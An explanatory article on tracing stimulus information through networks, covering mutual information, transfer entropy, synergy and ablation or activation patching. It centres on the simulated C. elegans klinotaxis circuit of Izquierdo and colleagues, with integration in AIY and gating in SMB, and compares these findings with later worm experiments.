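# Tracing stimulus information through trained neural networks to find integration and gating units

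## Measuring what a network's units carry, and testing it by removal

Information tracing is a method for studying networks of interacting units, such as nervous systems and artificial neural networks. An investigator presents many different stimuli, records every unit, and computes how much each unit's activity reveals about the stimulus at each moment. In *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit*, Izquierdo, Williams and Beer (2015) applied the method to a simulated circuit of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and identified one cell class that integrates two sensory signals and another that gates them. Artificial networks trained on a task are an obvious next target, because an experimenter can record every unit and disable any of them to see whether performance suffers.

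An artificial neural network consists of simple computing elements called units. A typical unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of that connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In a layered network, the signal runs once from input to output. A recurrent network also has connections that loop back, so activity at one time step influences the next and the network can hold a memory. A program sets the weights. In gradient descent, it works out which small change to each weight would lower the network's error on a batch of examples, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. In simulated evolution, it starts from a population of random networks, keeps and mutates those that perform best, and repeats this for thousands of generations. Izquierdo and colleagues used simulated evolution to find the unknown parameters of their worm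 circuit. Both procedures produce a long list of unlabeled numbers. "Unit" here also covers the larger components sometimes studied in large language models, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

### Information in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is:

$$H(X)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest reading a bit as one yes/no question, so entropy is the average number of questions needed to find out a variable's value.

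Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a stimulus $S$ and a unit's response $R$,

$$I(S;R)=H(S)-H(S\mid R)=\sum_{s,r}p(s,r)\log_2\frac{p(s,r)}{p(s)\,p(r)}$$

If two coins each look fair but agree 80% of the time, seeing one lowers the uncertainty about the other from 1 bit to 0.72, so their mutual information is 0.28 bits. Unlike a correlation coefficient, mutual information picks up nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones. But it doesn't specify the form of the relationship. Timme and Lapish point out that a value of 0.05 bits between two neurons is compatible with either excitation or inhibition.

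Mutual information is an average over all stimuli, and a unit may be very informative about one stimulus and nearly useless for the rest. Specific information breaks the average up by stimulus value:

$$I(S{=}s;R)=\sum_r p(r\mid s)\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p(s)}-\log_2\frac{1}{p(s\mid r)}\right]$$

Suppose there are four equally likely stimuli and a unit fires only for the fourth. Its specific information about the fourth is 2 bits, because firing identifies the stimulus. Its specific information about each of the others is 0.42 bits, because silence rules out only the fourth. The average over the four stimuli is 0.81 bits, which is the unit's mutual information with the stimulus. This formula for specific information is the most common, but there are others. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*,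 reject it because it is not additive, and use only ordinary mutual information.

Neither quantity has a direction. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two units influences the other. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy to fill the gap. With a memory of one time step, the transfer from $Y$ to $X$ is

$$T_{Y\to X}=I(X_{t+1};Y_t\mid X_t)$$

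that is, the information that $Y$'s present state gives about $X$'s next state when $X$'s own present state is already known. If $Y$ is a fresh coin flip at every step and $X$ repeats $Y$'s previous value, the transfer from $Y$ to $X$ is 1 bit and the transfer back is 0. If instead both units alternate between 0 and 1 in lockstep, their mutual information is 1 bit and the transfer is 0 in both directions, because each unit's past already fixes its future. Schreiber found exactly this in a lattice of coupled equations that had settled into a two-step rhythm. Positive transfer still falls short of proof that one unit drives another. A third unit that feeds both, with a longer delay to one of them, produces the same number. Conditioning on the third unit removes the problem where the investigator has recorded it, at the price of far more data.

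State-conditional information is the mutual information between stimulus and unit, computed separately for each internal state or context $c$:

$$I(S;R\mid C{=}c)=\sum_{s,r}p(s,r\mid c)\log_2\frac{p(s,r\mid c)}{p(s\mid c)\,p(r\mid c)}$$

Suppose the stimulus is a fair bit, and a unit repeats it when $c=1$ and stays at 0 when $c=0$. The unit carries 1 bit about the stimulus when $c=1$ and 0 bits when $c=0$. If both states are equally common, someone who pooled the trials would compute 0.31 bits and could easily mistake the unit for a noisy one.

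All of these formulas take probabilities as input. A trained network usually has no noise to supply them, so the investigator creates the distribution by choosing which stimuli to present, and every figure in bits is relative to that choice. Continuous activity also has to be binned, and Schreiber notes that mutual information between deterministically coupled variables grows without limit as the bins get finer. Comparisons between units under the same binning therefore mean more than the absolute values. Timme and Lapish cite a rule of thumb that calls for more than ten observations per possible joint state. With ten stimulus values and ten bins per unit, that is over 1,000 trials for one unit, over 10,000 for a pair and over 100,000 for a triple.

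### Copies and exclusive-or

Two units with identical scores may duplicate or complement each other, and their separate scores cannot show which. At one extreme is the copy case, where the target is a fair bit and units A and B both equal it. Each unit carries 1 bit about the target, and the pair also carries only 1 bit, because the units' information is redundant. At the other extreme is the exclusive-or case, where A and B are independent fair bits and the target is 1 exactly when they differ. Knowing either unit alone leaves the target at fifty-fifty, so each carries 0 bits, but the pair carries 1 bit, all of it synergy.

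Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, turned these ideas into an accounting scheme. For a target $T$,

$$I(T;A)=\text{Red}+\text{Unq}_A,\qquad I(T;B)=\text{Red}+\text{Unq}_B$$

$$I(T;A,B)=\text{Red}+\text{Unq}_A+\text{Unq}_B+\text{Syn}$$

where the unique parts are what one unit provides and the other does not. That makes three equations for four unknowns. If no part may be negative, the copy and exclusive-or cases have only one solution each. Most other cases need a separate definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer take, for each value of the target, the smaller of the two units' specific informations, and average these minima over the target's values.

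One of their worked examples helps in thinking about sensory cells. A stimulus rises, falls or stays steady with equal probability. Cell A is active only when the stimulus rises, and cell B only when it falls.

| Case | A alone | B alone | A and B together | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rise cell and fall cell | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

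(All values in bits. In the last row each cell also has 0.33 bits of unique information.)

The cells in the last row respond to opposite events but still carry redundant information, because each cell, whether active or silent, always rules out at least one of the three possibilities. Critics of Williams and Beer's definition raised a harder case, in which the sources are two independent bits and the target is the pair itself. The definition assigns them 1 bit of redundancy, although they share no information. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 proposed approaches, with no consensus among them. A synergy score for a trained network therefore depends on the definition used.

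Exclusive-or coding can arise without anyone designing it. Bohm and colleagues evolved networks of logic gates to repeat a stream of random bits after delays of one to eight steps. In one network that performed perfectly, two memory nodes held the bit for one of the outputs. Neither node alone carried any information about that bit, but together they determined it completely, as an encrypted message and its one-time key determine the original message.

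Transfer entropy also includes synergy, because conditioning on a variable removes the redundancy with it and adds the synergy, as Williams and Beer show in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011). Let $Y$ be a random bit. If $X$ copies $Y$, the transfer is 1 bit. If $Y=1$ flips $X$ and $Y=0$ leaves it unchanged, the transfer is still 1 bit, but $Y$ alone gives no information about $X$'s next value. Williams and Beer call the first case state-independent transfer and the second state-dependent transfer.

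### How integration and gating show up in the numbers

An integration unit combines information that reaches the network through separate inputs. Suppose a unit outputs the difference between the rise cell and the fall cell from the table. It carries the full 1.58 bits about the stimulus, while each of its inputs carries 0.92. Specific information shows the difference more clearly. The rise cell has 1.58 bits about rises and 0.58 about each of the other two values, while the integration unit has 1.58 bits about each of the three. Transfer entropy to the unit should be positive from both inputs. A unit further downstream may show the same profile of specific information only because it inherits the combined signal, so it matters where in the network the profile first appears. With two unrelated input signals, one also has to measure information about both jointly, because a unit that computes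 their exclusive-or carries no information about either one alone.

A gated unit passes stimulus information in some states and blocks it in others. Its state-conditional information is high in some states and close to zero in the rest, while the units that feed it stay informative throughout. If those units also lose the information, the block may lie further upstream. In real data, information transfer seldom switches fully on and off. Williams and Beer analysed recordings from a sleeping patient with apnea and plotted the transfer from heart rate to breathing against chest volume. Transfer was largest when chest volume was low, smaller when it was high, and smallest near the average.

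The gating signal is the input that opens or closes a gated unit. In the earlier example, the variable $c$ carries 0 bits about the stimulus, so a search for units that carry stimulus information misses it. Its role becomes visible only when the trials are sorted by its value, because the gated unit's information then changes between 0 and 1 bit. Any other variable that rises and falls with $c$ would sort the trials just as well, so identifying which one controls the gate requires intervening on the network.

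### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means disabling a unit and comparing the network's performance with and without it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives a precise definition: compute everything before unit $i$ in the normal way, set the unit's output to some value $a$, and let the rest of the network run from there. If $M(x)$ is the normal output for input $x$, $M_i(x,a)$ the altered output and $L$ the error, the effect of the ablation is the average increase in error,

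$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_i(x,a))-L(M(x))\big]$$

The experimenter has to choose the replacement value $a$. Zero ablation sets it to zero, which is simple but often misleading. If a unit's output is normally between 5 and 6, a zero gives later units an input that never occurred in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Mean ablation uses the unit's average over a set of inputs. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this deletes only the information that varies across the set. If every input is an English sentence, mean ablation preserves whatever the unit contributes about the text being English. Noise ablation uses random values, or adds random noise to the input and lets it spread through the network. Resample ablation uses the unit's value on another input and averages the effects over many draws.

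*The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours resampling as probably the most principled of the four, because it inserts only values that occur naturally, and stresses that it differs from mean ablation. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit outputs −1 or +1 equally often and the next unit uses only the square of that output. Resampling leaves the square at 1, but mean ablation inserts 0, a value the unit never produces, and the square drops to 0.

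Activation patching is a more targeted form of the same operation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one unit's value replaced by the value saved from the Louvre run. If the model's preference moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that unit carries information about the landmark that the model uses to answer. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would test for information about the language instead. Because the two prompts differ in only one feature, patching is a closer counterpart than removal to mutual information with a stimulus.

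The direction of the copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which copies activity from an altered prompt into a normal run to see what breaks, from denoising, which copies activity from the normal run into an altered one to see what recovers. Noising tests whether a unit is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. If a later unit needs input from both units A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If input from either A or B is enough, noising only one has no effect, and denoising one restores the behaviour.

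These choices affect results. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied how they corrupted the input and measured success, and got different answers about which components of a language model matter. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds the replacement value and the reference distribution to the settings that researchers often leave implicit.

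### Do the two tests pick the same units?

An investigator can thus rank a network's units by the information they carry and by the damage their removal does. If the two rankings agree, information tracing can locate the units on which a function depends. The mathematics does not guarantee that they will. In the copy case, each unit carries all the information, but removing one does no damage so long as the next unit can use either. In the exclusive-or case, removing one unit reduces the output to a guess, even though neither carries any information on its own. Whether the rankings agree in a trained network depends on how training has distributed the information among its units.

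Recent results on language models differ on how much removing selected units affects the model. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports that synergy predominates in the middle layers and that removing the units highest in synergy hurts performance most. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes units with a readable role, such as separating function words from content words, and finds that ablating a single one shifts the model's next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats (about 0.0014 bits). The paper's explanation is that training spread each feature across many units, so a fair test has to remove the feature from all of them at once.

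## What information tracing found in a simulated worm circuit

*C. elegans* finds food partly by following salt released by the bacteria it eats. One of its methods is klinotaxis, in which the worm gradually curves its path towards higher salt. As it crawls on its side, its head swings between the belly (ventral) side and the back (dorsal) side. It senses salt only at the tip of its head, so it cannot compare two places at once and has to rely on how the salt changes during each swing. If the salt rises during a swing, the path should bend towards the side the head is swinging to. A steering circuit therefore has to respond differently to the same signal depending on the phase of the swing. It also has to combine signals from two sensory neurons, one that responds mainly to rises in salt and another that responds mainly to falls.

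### A ten-neuron circuit tuned by simulated evolution

In *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior* (2013), Izquierdo and Beer built the model that the 2015 study later traced. They searched the connectome, the map of the worm's 302 neurons and their connections, for paths from ASE to SMB. ASE is the main pair of salt-sensing neurons, and SMB is a class of four neck motor neurons that sets the amplitude of the head swing. With no limit on path length, these paths run through 88% of the worm's neurons. Limiting each path to three connections left 23 neurons. When they also required at least two contacts between connected neurons, only two classes of interneurons, AIY and AIZ, remained between ASE and SMB.

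The resulting circuit has ten neurons. ASE, AIY and AIZ each have one left and one right cell (e.g. ASEL and ASER), and SMB has a dorsal and a ventral cell on each side. Both ASE cells connect to both AIY cells. AIYL connects to AIZL, which connects to the two left SMB cells, and the right side is wired the same way. Beyond the ASE connections, the two sides are linked only by gap junctions, which are direct electrical links, between the two AIY cells and between the two AIZ cells. The SMB cells also receive a sine wave with a period of 4.2 seconds, which represents the rhythm of crawling and reaches the dorsal and ventral cells in opposite phase.

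The voltage of AIZL, for example, follows

$$\tau\frac{dV_{\text{AIZL}}}{dt}=-V_{\text{AIZL}}+w\,\sigma(V_{\text{AIYL}}+\theta_{\text{AIYL}})+g\,(V_{\text{AIZR}}-V_{\text{AIZL}})$$

where $\tau$ sets how fast the voltage changes. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back to rest, the second is the input through the synapse from AIYL, and the third is the current through the gap junction. The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a cell's voltage into its output. It is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, and the bias $\theta$ determines which voltages fall on the steep part. On the flat parts the cell is saturated: its output hardly changes whatever its input does. At the end of the chain, the neck turns at a rate proportional to the total output of the dorsal SMB cells minus that of the ventral ones.

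A wiring diagram does not show which connections excite and which inhibit, or how strong they are. Izquierdo and Beer used a genetic algorithm, a form of simulated evolution, to set these 20 unknown values. Each run maintained 60 candidate circuits for 300 generations and scored them by how close a simulated worm stayed to a salt peak, averaged over 50 trials that began 4.5 cm from the peak. A score of 0 means no net approach, and a score near 1 means the worm approached quickly and stayed close. Of 100 runs, 17 failed to reach 0.5. Izquierdo and Beer kept the 27 circuits that scored at least 0.75. These circuits steered by klinotaxis, although the score did not specifically reward curving. They did equally well in a gradient with a different shape from the one they had evolved in.

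The circuit is therefore a small optimised network with worm-like wiring, so tracing results are findings about that network and only predictions about the worm.

### Two ways of presenting salt

Izquierdo and colleagues used two assays in which the simulated worm's movements did not affect the salt it sensed. In the concentration step assay, the salt level jumps once by an amount $\Delta c$. In the information clamp assay, it changes at a constant rate $\dot c$ for the whole trial. The ASE cells respond to changes, so their output stays constant under the clamp, and any fluctuation in the information further along the circuit must come from the oscillating input to SMB.

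In both assays, the changes were spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, about the range a simulated worm encounters while steering. Izquierdo and colleagues presented 2,200 stimuli, recorded every cell throughout, and sorted the outputs into 50 bins, with some smoothing between neighbouring bins. They then computed mutual information, specific information and transfer entropy at each moment rather than averaging over the trial. They divided every value by the entropy of the stimulus, so 1 means the cell's output identifies the stimulus completely.

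A rule of thumb calls for ten observations per joint state, so 50 bins and even five stimulus values would require 2,500 presentations, more than the 2,200 used. But that rule is meant for noisy recordings. This model always responds the same way to the same stimulus, so bin width affects the results more than chance does. Izquierdo and colleagues repeated the analysis with 20 to 200 bins. The amounts of information changed, but the ranking of the cells and the timing of the peaks and troughs did not, and they base their conclusions only on the ranking and timing.

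### Rises and falls come together in one AIY cell

After a step change in salt, each ASE cell's mutual information with the stimulus follows the same curve. It climbs steeply, stays level for over half a swing cycle, then decays slowly. The cells differ only in their specific information. ASEL identifies every rise in salt exactly but provides only 1 bit about a fall, because its silence rules out half of the possible stimuli, and the reverse is true of ASER.

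In the best-performing circuit, AIYL has high specific information about steps of every size, both rises and falls, and transfer entropy shows that it receives information from both ASE cells. AIYL is therefore an integration unit, and it is the first cell in the circuit with information about the full range of steps. AIYR receives the same two connections at similar strengths but carries information only about the largest rises. The two cells differ because AIYL's bias places the steep part of its output curve near the middle of its inputs, while AIYR's bias is so much more negative that most inputs leave it on the flat part.

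Some information also crosses from AIYL to AIYR through their gap junction, but not enough to equalize the amount in the two cells. When Izquierdo and colleagues blocked the junction and measured the information again, the difference between the cells was just as large.

In the next layer, AIZL and AIZR carry about the same information across the whole range, even though the only synapse onto AIZR comes from the uninformative AIYR. Transfer entropy shows that information enters AIZL through its synapse from AIYL and then crosses to AIZR through the gap junction. This time, blocking the junction changed the result substantially, because AIZR lost information and the pair became unequal. The AIY gap junction is stronger in this circuit, but it transfers less information because the voltage change it passes on reaches a saturated cell and doesn't affect that cell's output.

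### How the SMB cells act as gates

Izquierdo and colleagues varied the point in the swing at which the step occurred and measured the information in each SMB cell 50 milliseconds later. Each cell carried information about the step at some points in the swing and little or none at others, and the dorsal and ventral cells alternated. The gating signal is the sine wave, which carries no information about the salt.

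Saturation produces the gate. The sine wave moves each cell's input back and forth along its output curve, and in the evolved circuits the steep part of the curve lies to one side of that range. When the dorsal cell's input is on the steep part, the ventral cell's is on a flat part, and half a cycle later they have swapped. Suppose, for example, that the signal from AIZ adds 0.5 to a cell's input. At the centre of the curve, this raises the output from 0.50 to 0.62. If the sine wave has pushed the input to 5, the same signal raises the output only from 0.993 to 0.996.

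The flat part of the curve still preserves information about the step, because the curve rises slightly there and the model has no noise. A precise enough measurement would recover the step from the third decimal place of the output. But with 50 bins covering outputs from 0 to 1, each bin is 0.02 wide, so a change of 0.12 spans six bins while a change of 0.003 usually stays inside one. This kind of gate is therefore closed only relative to some level of precision. It still works for steering because the neck responds to the size of the change in output, and a change of 0.003 barely moves it.

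Because the worm alternates between dorsal and ventral swings, the same salt signal can turn it in opposite directions depending on when it arrives. A rise in salt halfway through a ventral swing weakens the dorsal turn that follows, so the path rotates ventrally, towards the salt. Half a cycle later, the same rise weakens a ventral turn instead. This works only if the response is brief. Information about a step change in salt lasts 1.9 seconds in the ASE cells and another 0.65 seconds in the rest of the simulated worm, for a total slightly longer than one swing.

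### How much information reaches the neck

Under the information clamp, Izquierdo and colleagues measured how much of the information in ASE each later layer preserves.

| Layer | Share of the information about the salt change |
|---|---|
| ASE | 100% |
| AIY | 80.2% |
| AIZ | 76.3% |
| SMB | 58.2% to 76.2%, depending on the phase of the swing |
| Neck | 0.08% to 58.6%, with an average of 48.4% |

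(Best-performing circuit. Each row treats all the cells of a layer together.)

The neck keeps about half of the information for most of the cycle, but briefly has almost none as the sine wave crosses zero. At that moment, the dorsal and ventral SMB cells are equally active and cancel each other out in the neck. The SMB layer still holds at least 58.2% of the information, so looking only at the SMB cells would not reveal that almost none of it affects the movement.

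The neck also has more information about small changes in salt than about large ones, and more about rises than falls. A freely steering simulated worm also tends to encounter small changes and rises more often, because it spends most of its time moving across the gradient or towards the peak. When Izquierdo and colleagues replaced the even spread of stimuli with this realistic distribution, the specific information in the neck became more uniform.

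### Why 27 different circuits gave the same picture

The 27 high-scoring circuits differ widely in their parameters. Most connection strengths are spread over the whole range the search allowed, and the circuits do not fall into clear groups. Their information flow is nevertheless similar. On average across the ensemble, one AIY cell integrates, the AIZ gap junction evens out the next layer, the SMB cells gate, and about half of the information reaches the neck. The best circuit differs mainly in having most of its SMB information on the right side, whereas the ensemble is more balanced.

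Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that general principles of a nervous system may lie in its patterns of information flow rather than its physiological details. But all 27 circuits have the same wiring, which can also explain part of their agreement because it restricts how information can flow. Signals from the two ASE cells cannot meet before AIY, the two AIZ cells can share information only through their gap junction, and only SMB receives the oscillation. Mutual information also does not distinguish excitation from inhibition, so two circuits with opposite signs on their synapses can have identical traces.

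The wiring does not explain why only one AIY cell integrates. Both cells could integrate, or one could integrate and pass the result to the other through the gap junction. Izquierdo and colleagues suggest that the circuits evolved a single integrating cell because this arrangement requires the least tuning. Their averages probably exaggerate the gap between the two cells somewhat, because they first labelled the AIY cell with more information in each circuit as the main one, which creates some difference even between cells that differ only by chance. But the 2013 analysis, which measured responses instead of information, supports the finding. At least one AIY cell responded to rises and falls in distinguishable ways in 25 of the 27 circuits, and both cells did so in only one circuit.

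The traced ensemble includes only high-scoring circuits, so how closely the pattern is tied to success remains unclear without also checking whether it appears in circuits that steer badly.

### Removing cells from the simulated circuit

In the 2015 study, Izquierdo and colleagues intervened only by blocking gap junctions, and they measured how this changed information. They did not remove AIY or SMB cells to test whether the simulated worm could still steer. Izquierdo and Beer had done that two years earlier in the same ensemble by setting the output of one cell at a time to zero.

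Removing a single AIY cell severely impaired steering in most circuits, though some could still steer. Removing a single AIZ cell substantially impaired steering in all 27. The effects of removing a single SMB cell varied widely. All four SMB cells mattered in 18 circuits, and at least two were crucial in the other nine, but no particular subset was consistently responsible across the circuits. Removing a whole class would have been uninformative, because every path from ASE to the neck runs through every class.

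Neither paper compares the two measures cell by cell, but the measures agree in broad outline and differ in the details. The two AIZ cells carry nearly the same information, but unlike in the copy case, neither is dispensable. AIZL connects only to the left SMB cells and AIZR only to the right ones, so neither can replace the other.

The AIY results are harder to explain, because in most circuits removing either AIY cell did severe harm. If one cell does the integrating, removing the other should do little harm, and Izquierdo and Beer expected this of any circuit in which only one AIY cell is sensitive to the full range of changes. The less informative cell may respond to changes that the other misses. On average, a single AIY cell was sensitive to only 0.65 of the range that the pair covered together, compared with 0.83 for a single AIZ cell. Alternatively, the harm may have come from setting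 the removed cell's output to zero. A cell stuck at a high output carries no information, but it supplies AIZ with a steady input, and losing that input may push AIZ into saturation. Mean ablation would separate the two explanations, because it would leave the steady input in place.

Gating appears in the SMB cells throughout the ensemble, but the motor neurons that a circuit can do without differ from one circuit to the next. So the circuits are more alike in where information flows than in which cells they depend on.

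### The gate in living worms

Izquierdo and colleagues note that the gating occurs in SMB because that is where the model feeds in the oscillation. In a real worm, they say, it could occur in any component that receives the rhythm of crawling, including the interneurons and even the muscles of the head and neck.

Ayaka Matsumoto, Yuichi Iino and colleagues have since studied SMB directly in *Neuronal sensorimotor integration guiding salt concentration navigation in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2024). They developed a microfluidic device in which a worm can swing its head freely while the salt around it changes. According to the University of Tokyo's *Follow the salt* (2024), a fall in salt activated SMBD, the dorsal member of the class, only in the phase of its activity that corresponded to the neck bending towards the ventral side. When the researchers activated SMBD artificially during a ventral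 bend, the next ventral bend was shallower, which would turn the worm away from the side with less salt.

This is good support for the model, because the same stimulus has an effect in one phase but not in another, and activating the cell changes the movement in the predicted direction. It does not quite test the information result, which concerns a graded range of salt changes and an alternation between dorsal and ventral cells. A phase-dependent response in SMBD also does not prove that the gate is there, because the signal may already depend on the phase when it arrives. *A Gate-and-Switch Model for Head Orientation Behaviors in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes a possible alternative site, a single interneuron that coordinates posture, sensation and movement and lies outside the ten-neuron circuit.

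### Sensing and integration in living worms

In the model, the two ASE cells respond identically except that ASEL detects rises in salt and ASER detects falls. Recordings confirm this difference but not the symmetry. *An Excitatory/Inhibitory Switch From Asymmetric Sensory Neurons Defines Postsynaptic Tuning* reports that ASEL responded quickly to a rise from 0 to 50 mM of salt and then returned at once to its steady level, whereas ASER's response to the opposite change was large and long-lasting. Steering does not seem to need the symmetry. In a later simulation, *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk*, ASEL sometimes responds fully to a rise and sometimes not at all, and the worm's turns still depend on the phase of the swing.

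The ASE cells also differ in importance. *Roles of the ClC chloride channel CLH-1 in food-associated salt chemotaxis behavior* reports that input to ASER is necessary and sufficient for well-fed worms to steer by klinotaxis. Izquierdo and colleagues had allowed that either ASE cell alone could in principle support rudimentary steering, since each provides 1 bit about the changes it does not detect. They cite experiments in which worms with only ASER still found salt, while results for worms with only ASEL were mixed. If ASER is enough, combining the two signals in AIY may improve the worm's steering without being essential to it.

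In the traced circuit, AIZ responds to salt in the wrong direction. AIY excites AIZ, and AIZ becomes less active when salt falls. Physiologists later found that AIY inhibits AIZ in real worms, and that AIZ becomes more active along with ASER when salt falls. Hironaka and Sumi (2025), in *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*, repeated the evolutionary search with the AIY–AIZ synapses constrained to be inhibitory. Their best constrained circuit scored 0.877 and reproduced the recorded AIZ response, while their best unconstrained circuit scored 0.855 with the response reversed. Good steering is therefore weak evidence that a circuit works like the worm's. Mutual information would not have revealed the error either, because it doesn't depend on whether a response is an increase or a decrease.

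The most serious challenge to the model comes from removal experiments. Every signal in the model passes through AIY and AIZ, but a reviewer of Hironaka and Sumi pointed out that experiments in 2014 found that removing AIY or AIZ from living worms had essentially no effect on how well the worms reached their preferred salt concentration. Hironaka and Sumi reply that this score also counts klinokinesis, a second strategy in which the worm makes sharp turns more often when conditions get worse, so it could hide a loss of klinotaxis.

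More specific experiments partly answer that objection. Researchers used light to switch on ASER whenever the worm's head swung to one side, which imitates a salt gradient across its path, and measured only the gradual curving. Worms curve towards lower or higher salt depending on the concentration they were raised in. Without AIY, they no longer curved towards lower salt, but they still curved towards higher salt, the direction the model was evolved to steer in. Removing both AIA and AIB, two interneuron classes that are not in the ten-neuron circuit, reduced curving in both directions. *Continuous odor profile monitoring to study olfactory navigation in small animals* cites an earlier finding that worms without AIB curve more strongly in a salt gradient. The real circuit evidently has parallel routes, some of which can take over from others, and the rules that reduced the connectome to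 ten neurons removed them from the model.

Removing an interneuron can also affect movement in general. *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis* found that worms following an odour made almost no turns in one behavioural state when AIZ was disrupted, but many when AIY was disrupted. A worm that hardly turns may steer badly even if AIZ carries no information that klinotaxis needs.

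The 2015 study's most distinctive prediction, that one AIY cell integrates while its partner carries little information, still appears to be open. Testing it would require recording or removing AIYL and AIYR separately, but the experiments on AIY described here acted on both at once. In the study's preprint, Izquierdo and colleagues wrote that a 2013 doctoral thesis had validated three features of the model in living worms: the necessity of its neurons, the speed of the ASE response and a left/right asymmetry. They omitted that statement from the published version and presented the findings as hypotheses for future experiments.

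## Why carrying information and having an effect can come apart

A mismatch between where information flows and which units matter, like the one in the simulated worm circuits, is expected. Information is a property of a unit's recorded activity, while the effect of removing the unit depends on how the rest of the network uses that activity. Networks small enough to check by hand show how much the two can differ.

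### Defining information flow about a message

In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) set out to define what it means for information about a variable, which they call the message, to flow through a network. In a tracing experiment, the message is the stimulus or a feature of it. They unroll the network in time, so each unit appears once per time step and sends signals only to the next step. They treat a unit's memory as a signal the unit sends to itself at the next step.

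They then impose one requirement, the broken telephone property: if at some moment no signal has any information flow about the message, no later signal may have any.

The simplest definition of information flow, which says a signal has flow whenever its mutual information with the message is positive, can miss the path a message takes. Suppose unit A holds the message $M$, a fair bit, and unit C generates an independent fair bit $Z$ and sends it to both A and B. A then sends B the exclusive-or of the two bits, $M\oplus Z$. B can recover $M$ by combining the two signals it receives, but neither signal alone carries any information about $M$. Under this definition, the message therefore seems to vanish for one step and then reappear at B.

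Conditioning on another signal fixes this case, because $M\oplus Z$ gives 1 bit about $M$ once $Z$ is known. But conditioning on one signal at a time fails if A masks the message with two random bits. Conditioning on all the other signals at once also fails if the network holds two copies each of $M\oplus Z$ and $Z$, because each copy adds nothing once its duplicate is known.

The final definition therefore considers every possible set of other signals. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, adapted it to the units of artificial networks. A unit $V$ has flow about $M$ if it is informative given at least one set $\mathcal{V}'$ of units in the same layer, which may be the empty set. The amount of flow is the largest value that any set produces:

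$$\mathcal{F}_M(V)=\max_{\mathcal{V}'} I\big(M;X(V)\mid X(\mathcal{V}')\big)$$

The single-cell measurements in the worm study correspond to the empty set.

The 2020 paper proves that this kind of definition satisfies the broken telephone property. Such a definition also guarantees an unbroken path of flow from the input to any unit whose output depends on the message.

In the example, C's signal $Z$ has flow about $M$, although C never received the message. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a unit an orphan and argue that no definition based on recordings can avoid orphans. The signals $M\oplus Z$ and $Z$ are each a fair bit independent of $M$, and together they determine $M$. Swapping their labels leaves the statistics unchanged, so a measure that assigns flow to one must assign it to the other. Flow is also not conserved, because a unit can send copies of the same information to several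 others.

Applying the definition takes a lot of computation because each additional unit doubles the number of sets to check. Treating the ten neurons of the worm circuit as one layer would give 512 sets per unit, but a layer of 100 units gives about $6\times10^{29}$, so a study of a large network has to restrict the search.

### A dead end and a gate

Even with this definition, flow does not predict the effect of an intervention. The 2021 paper gives a counterexample in each direction.

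A unit can compute a feature closely related to the message even if all its outgoing weights are zero. Its flow can then be arbitrarily large, but removing the unit changes nothing. Venkatesh and colleagues also define a weighted flow, which multiplies a unit's flow by the size of an outgoing weight and is therefore zero here. They call the weighting heuristic, and it accounts only for the unit's direct connections. If a unit feeds two others whose contributions cancel later, its outgoing weights can be large but its effect is still zero. The dorsal and ventral SMB cells of the simulated worm briefly cancel in this way during every swing.

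The other counterexample is a gate. Let $M$ be a fair bit, let $W$ be 0 or −2 with equal probability, independently of $M$, and let

$$Y=\max(0,\,M+W)$$

This function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with zero and is a standard choice in artificial networks. When $W=0$, $Y$ equals $M$. When $W=-2$, the sum is −2 or −1, so $Y$ is 0 whatever the message is.

$W$ carries 0 bits about $M$. This remains true after conditioning on other units in its layer, as long as $W$ is independent of them too, so its flow is zero. Like the gated unit used earlier to illustrate state-conditional information, $Y$ carries 0.311 bits about $M$ over all trials and an average of 0.5 bits once $W$ is known. Tracing therefore finds the gated unit $Y$ but misses the gating signal $W$.

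Ablating $W$ does change the output, but how it changes depends on the replacement value.

| Treatment of $W$ | Output $Y$ | Information in $Y$ about $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | Equals $M$ when $W=0$, otherwise 0 | 0.311 bits |
| Fixed at 0 (zero ablation) | Always equals $M$ | 1 bit |
| Fixed at its mean of −1 (mean ablation) | Always 0 | 0 bits |
| Replaced by its value on a random trial (resample ablation) | Equals $M$ in a random half of trials, otherwise 0 | 0.311 bits |

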